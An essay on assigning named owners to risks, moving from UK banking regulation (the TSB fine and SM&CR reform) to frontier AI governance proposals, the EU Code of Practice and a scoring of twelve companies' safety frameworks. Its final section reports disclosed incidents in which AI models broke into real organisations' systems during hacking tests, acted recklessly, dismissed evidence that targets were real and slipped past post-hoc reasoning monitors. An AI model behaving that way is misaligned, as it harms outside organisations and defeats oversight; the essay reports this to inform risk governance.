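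The PRA fined Abarca because it found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure proper supervision of SABIS, not simply because the risk he owned had materialised. He had relied on the letter without enough investigation or challenge, and had not made sure that TSB kept reassessing SABIS. The PRA made no finding that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly. It set the penalty at 15% of his relevant annual income of £777,357, or £116,600, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million after a similar discount.

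Much of this supports Power. TSB produced identical statements and an enormous memorandum, but the board did not see the letter behind the most important assurance. The case also shows that real authority is not enough if the owner accepts poor information. Having one owner may have made this worse, since the board and the other executives relied on Abarca's word that SABIS was ready. Having worked for a supplier helps an owner know whom to ask, but may also make the owner less likely to doubt what the supplier says.

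The case is weaker evidence about whether the regime works overall. The threat of a personal fine did not prevent this failure, and the fine came five years after it. But published cases cannot show how many failures worried managers prevented, because a prevented failure never leads to an enforcement notice.

### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The government now thinks the regime is too burdensome. HM Treasury and both regulators opened consultations in July 2025, and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026) set out the resulting plan, which aims to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability. The Treasury concluded that several legal requirements add administration without further improving governance or conduct.

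Some of the 58 respondents said that the annual certificates firms issue to staff below senior managers had become a formality. Power would have predicted this, but firms pay for the certificates and have an interest in calling them useless, just as they had an interest in praising the regime to their regulator in 2020.

The plan would remove the certification rules and the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from legislation so that regulators could write simpler ones. Firms could also make some senior appointments by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, but the people appointed would have the same duties as before. Some respondents warned that having too few senior roles could leave gaps, and wanted key risks to remain "clearly owned".

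Most of the first changes, which did not need legislation, took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). Firms now have up to six months to report changes to statements of responsibilities (*Key update on SM&CR reforms*, by the law firm HFW). This saves paperwork, but the regulator's copy could name the wrong person for months. The other changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which began in the House of Lords in May and was before the Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

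The regulators opened a second round of consultations on 22 October 2026. They propose to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA estimates would save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Far fewer roles would face enhanced checks (Bank of England, *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime*, 2026). Lawyers warn that unsuitable people could get through if companies only have to notify the FCA of some appointments (Law360, *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*).

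## How has the rule been applied to frontier AI?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually say who decides whether to release a model but seldom say who owns each risk it poses. Researchers have proposed ways to fill that gap, and an EU code of practice addresses part of it.

### A chain of managers

When Schuett proposed the three lines model for AI companies in December 2022, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller research labs appeared to be using it. The big companies had risk teams, but these mostly dealt with business risks such as litigation. Schuett was more concerned with harm to individuals and society.

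In Schuett's proposal, responsibility starts with the people closest to the work and rises through their managers. At a research lab, the lowest level is the research lead, a senior researcher in charge of one project. At a big technology company, it is the manager of an AI product, or of its AI component if the product does other things too. Mid-level managers are responsible for wider areas, such as gaming. An executive, such as the chief technology officer, has ultimate responsibility. Several executives could share that role, but Schuett usually advises against this because it "can dilute responsibilities".

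A chief risk officer in the second line would be the "single point of accountability" for the risk management process. That officer answers for whether the company assesses its risks properly, while the executive in charge of research or products answers for the risks themselves. Schuett also advises big companies to expand their existing risk teams, because a separate AI risk team could diffuse responsibility. He adds that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, so a lab that relies on them may have a weaker second line than it thinks.

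Schuett expects this arrangement to expose gaps in how a company covers its risks. Nobody may be responsible for a risk, or it may be unclear who is, so that two teams each assume the other is dealing with it. Even a clearly assigned owner may lack the expertise, information or time to manage the risk. At TSB, for example, the owner of the migration risk knew too little about the suppliers.

Schuett thinks it plausible that gaps in responsibility contributed to some of the cases classed as moderate or severe in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. However, he knows of no public data on this and calls the issue speculative.

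His proposal assigns roles but does not give each risk a named owner. Assigning roles works well for a risk that arises within one project. But a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon might come from the work of several teams. The chain of managers would lead to an executive responsible for that risk along with everything else, and possibly nobody below the executive would be managing it.

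### An owner for each risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives each risk an owner, defined as "a person responsible for the management of a particular risk", and assigns the role to designated senior managers. Unlike ISO's definition, this one does not mention authority, so the owner's authority has to come from seniority. Most of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

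Campos and colleagues exclude the chief risk officer from owning risks. That officer advises and challenges the senior managers who make decisions, which is difficult for someone making the same decisions. Without that challenge, Campos and colleagues expect deadlines and performance targets to take priority over safety.

Their suggested risk register records the risk owner in one field and the action plan, with its own responsibilities, timelines and resources, in another. This avoids the ambiguity of the single "Owner" column in HM Treasury's sample.

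The register also specifies when the owner must act. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator measures how well the company's protections work. The company links the two by deciding in advance how much protection each level of danger requires. In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on the cybersecurity test Cybench must be kept under a specified level of security, so that the risk of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. If the company can't provide the required protection, it must pause development.

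A threshold set in advance makes it harder for an owner to rate a high risk as medium and hope that it improves. An owner who sees the threshold crossed must also be able to halt development or quickly reach someone who can. But Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously link test scores to real-world harm, so for now an owner would still rely heavily on judgment.

Senior owners have the most authority over a risk but may be the last to hear about it. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have reasons to pass on good news and filter out bad, which can leave the top of a company with a small fraction of the relevant information.

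### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public or society. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

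The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with responsibility in Commitment 8. The final text of July 2025 divides it into four parts and describes an arrangement that the EU will presume to be adequate:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A board committee or another independent body |
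| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or product development, with operational managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Testing whether the company's processes are adequate and reporting to the board or another independent body | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

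This is close to Schuett's proposal, including the chain of managers below the executives. The Code also requires companies to give the people responsible for risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. This addresses Schuett's case of a person who is responsible for a risk but can't manage it.

Commitment 8 assigns ownership to suitable executives in the plural, and does not require a named person or a separate owner for each risk. A company could therefore make its heads of research and product jointly responsible for the same risk, which would lose much of the benefit of a single owner. A signatory could follow the stricter rule within the Code by writing one name beside each risk.

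### Twelve company frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies say how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. In a study done at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, using Campos and colleagues' proposals as the benchmark. Several people worked on both papers.

One criterion is whether the company has "clearly defined risk owners for every key risk identified and tracked". Ideally, the framework names the ultimate owner of each risk. At a minimum, it should show that the company has designated responsible executives as risk owners. The table gives each company's scores for risk owners, an executive risk officer, and a dedicated risk committee of managers.

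| Company | Risk owners | Executive risk officer | Management risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Cohere | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
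| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 10% | 0% | 0% |

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has the best score for a committee and none for individual risk owners. Its Frontier AI Governance Board has four senior officials, including the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Microsoft has the opposite pattern. Campos and colleagues recommend having both a committee and individual owners, but no company in the study scored well on both.

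Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant training and deployment decisions and oversees how the company implements its framework. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer owns the risks or advises those who do, and gave Anthropic partial credit for each role. The distinction matters because an officer who approves a model and also checks that the approval process works is partly checking their own decisions.

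Cohere scored 25% for having a risk officer because its chief executive delegates risk authority to the chief scientist. That credit may belong under risk ownership instead. Schuett puts a chief scientific officer at the top of the first line, with the risk owners, and a chief scientist who runs research could hardly give independent advice about it.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and makes recommendations, but "Leadership" is responsible for final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Accepting residual risk is central to a risk owner's job, but here a group does it instead of one person. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework listed three internal councils, while a later version refers less specifically to an "appropriate governance function".

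Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies lag on governance because they have not adopted practices that other industries already use, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. This seems right for ownership, since naming an owner for each risk requires no scientific breakthrough, although finding someone with enough knowledge and authority is harder. Ownership makes up only about 1.6% of the study's overall score, and OpenAI came second overall despite scoring 10% on it.

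### Microsoft's 75%

Microsoft's score for risk owners is based on a passage about releasing models. Staff send their assessment of a model to "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)". Staff must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The executives or their delegates make the final decision and must also judge whether staff prepared the recommendation in good faith.

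These executives have power because they can refuse. But in the passage, Microsoft doesn't name them or say how many there are or who may act for them. Microsoft tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. It doesn't assign any of these to a particular executive in the passage. The passage also covers a single decision, whereas a risk owner has to manage the risk for as long as it lasts.

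Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the passage gives no further detail, yet 75% on their scale means that only minor gaps remain. They also quote part of the passage to support a second 75%, for Microsoft's rules on release decisions. A score closer to Anthropic's 50% would be easier to defend, since Anthropic at least specifies that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Without Microsoft's 75%, no company in the study would have scored above 50% for risk owners.

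### Documents and conduct

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies publish, not what they do. This matters especially for ownership because companies normally keep their risk registers private. Google DeepMind could have a named owner for every risk and still score 0%. A company could also publish a good list of owners and ignore it. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report.

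Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises an owner for every risk, a regulator can check whether it has kept that promise. A sensible compromise would be to publish the owner's job title and keep the name in the internal register, where an auditor could see it.

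The scores also reflect the frameworks at the time they were assessed, so the table can't show who owns the risks at these companies now. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic explained why.

### A register row for a test that went wrong

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three incidents in July, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September. One outside partner had built all the tests. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards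 that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal for such tests.

The register entry below shows how a company could assign the risk of this happening again. The entry is invented, including its names and ratings, and does not come from Anthropic. The row is printed vertically to fit the page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A partner leaves a test environment connected to the internet, so a model attempting a hacking exercise breaks into real systems and harms the organisations that run them |
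| Inherent impact / likelihood | High / High |
| Controls in place | Check of the network before every test; clear limits in the model's instructions; live monitor that can end the test |
| Residual impact / likelihood | High / Low |
| Action planned | Inspect each partner's test environment; rehearse an emergency stop |
| Target date | Before the next external test |
| Escalate when | A partner can't show that its environment is sealed, or a model reaches any outside system |
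| Risk owner | J. Doe, executive in charge of model testing |
| Action owners | R. Roe, security engineer (inspections); P. Poe, test manager (emergency stop) |

The controls are based on measures that Anthropic introduced or asked its partners to adopt after the incidents. The residual impact stays high because the controls do more to make a break-in less likely than to limit the damage from one. Anthropic found that in a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved this way about 30% of the time, although Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

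J. Doe is the best choice to own this risk if the job includes deciding which tests go ahead, because that decision creates the risk. Several others could plausibly own it. The outside partner controls the test environment, but it can't decide whether the AI company hands over a model, and the company would still have to answer for what its model did. A head of security would understand the network but might have no say over when tests take place. The chief risk officer should be checking the owner's work, and so shouldn't be the owner.

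J. Doe would need the authority to stop any test immediately, including one that has to finish before a product launch. Each run in the real incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone who was warned promptly and had the power to intervene might have had time to act. J. Doe would also need the authority to withhold models from a partner that hadn't met the company's conditions, and to pay for better isolation and monitoring without waiting for the next budget. If the chief executive could overrule a stop to protect a launch date, the register should name the chief executive as the person who accepted the risk.

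Anthropic used powers of this kind after the incidents. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and set conditions for partners before resuming the tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company said it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It's not clear from this account whether anyone owned the risk beforehand, so we can't conclude that the lack of an owner caused the incidents. An owner could have found the weakness by asking what would happen if the configuration was wrong, but a good security review could have found it too.

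The owner would also need reliable information. One of the incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after its first search had missed the relevant records. Anthropic also tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event. They failed to flag the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. J. Doe should therefore have network records to compare with the monitors' reports, and someone outside the testing team to check both.

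Even then, J. Doe could only contain the problem. Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. The people who train the models would have to change that behaviour, and J. Doe has no authority over them. The register needs a second row for the models' behaviour, with an owner on the training team. It also needs a more senior executive who owns the combined risk and can delay a test or a launch until both owners are ready.
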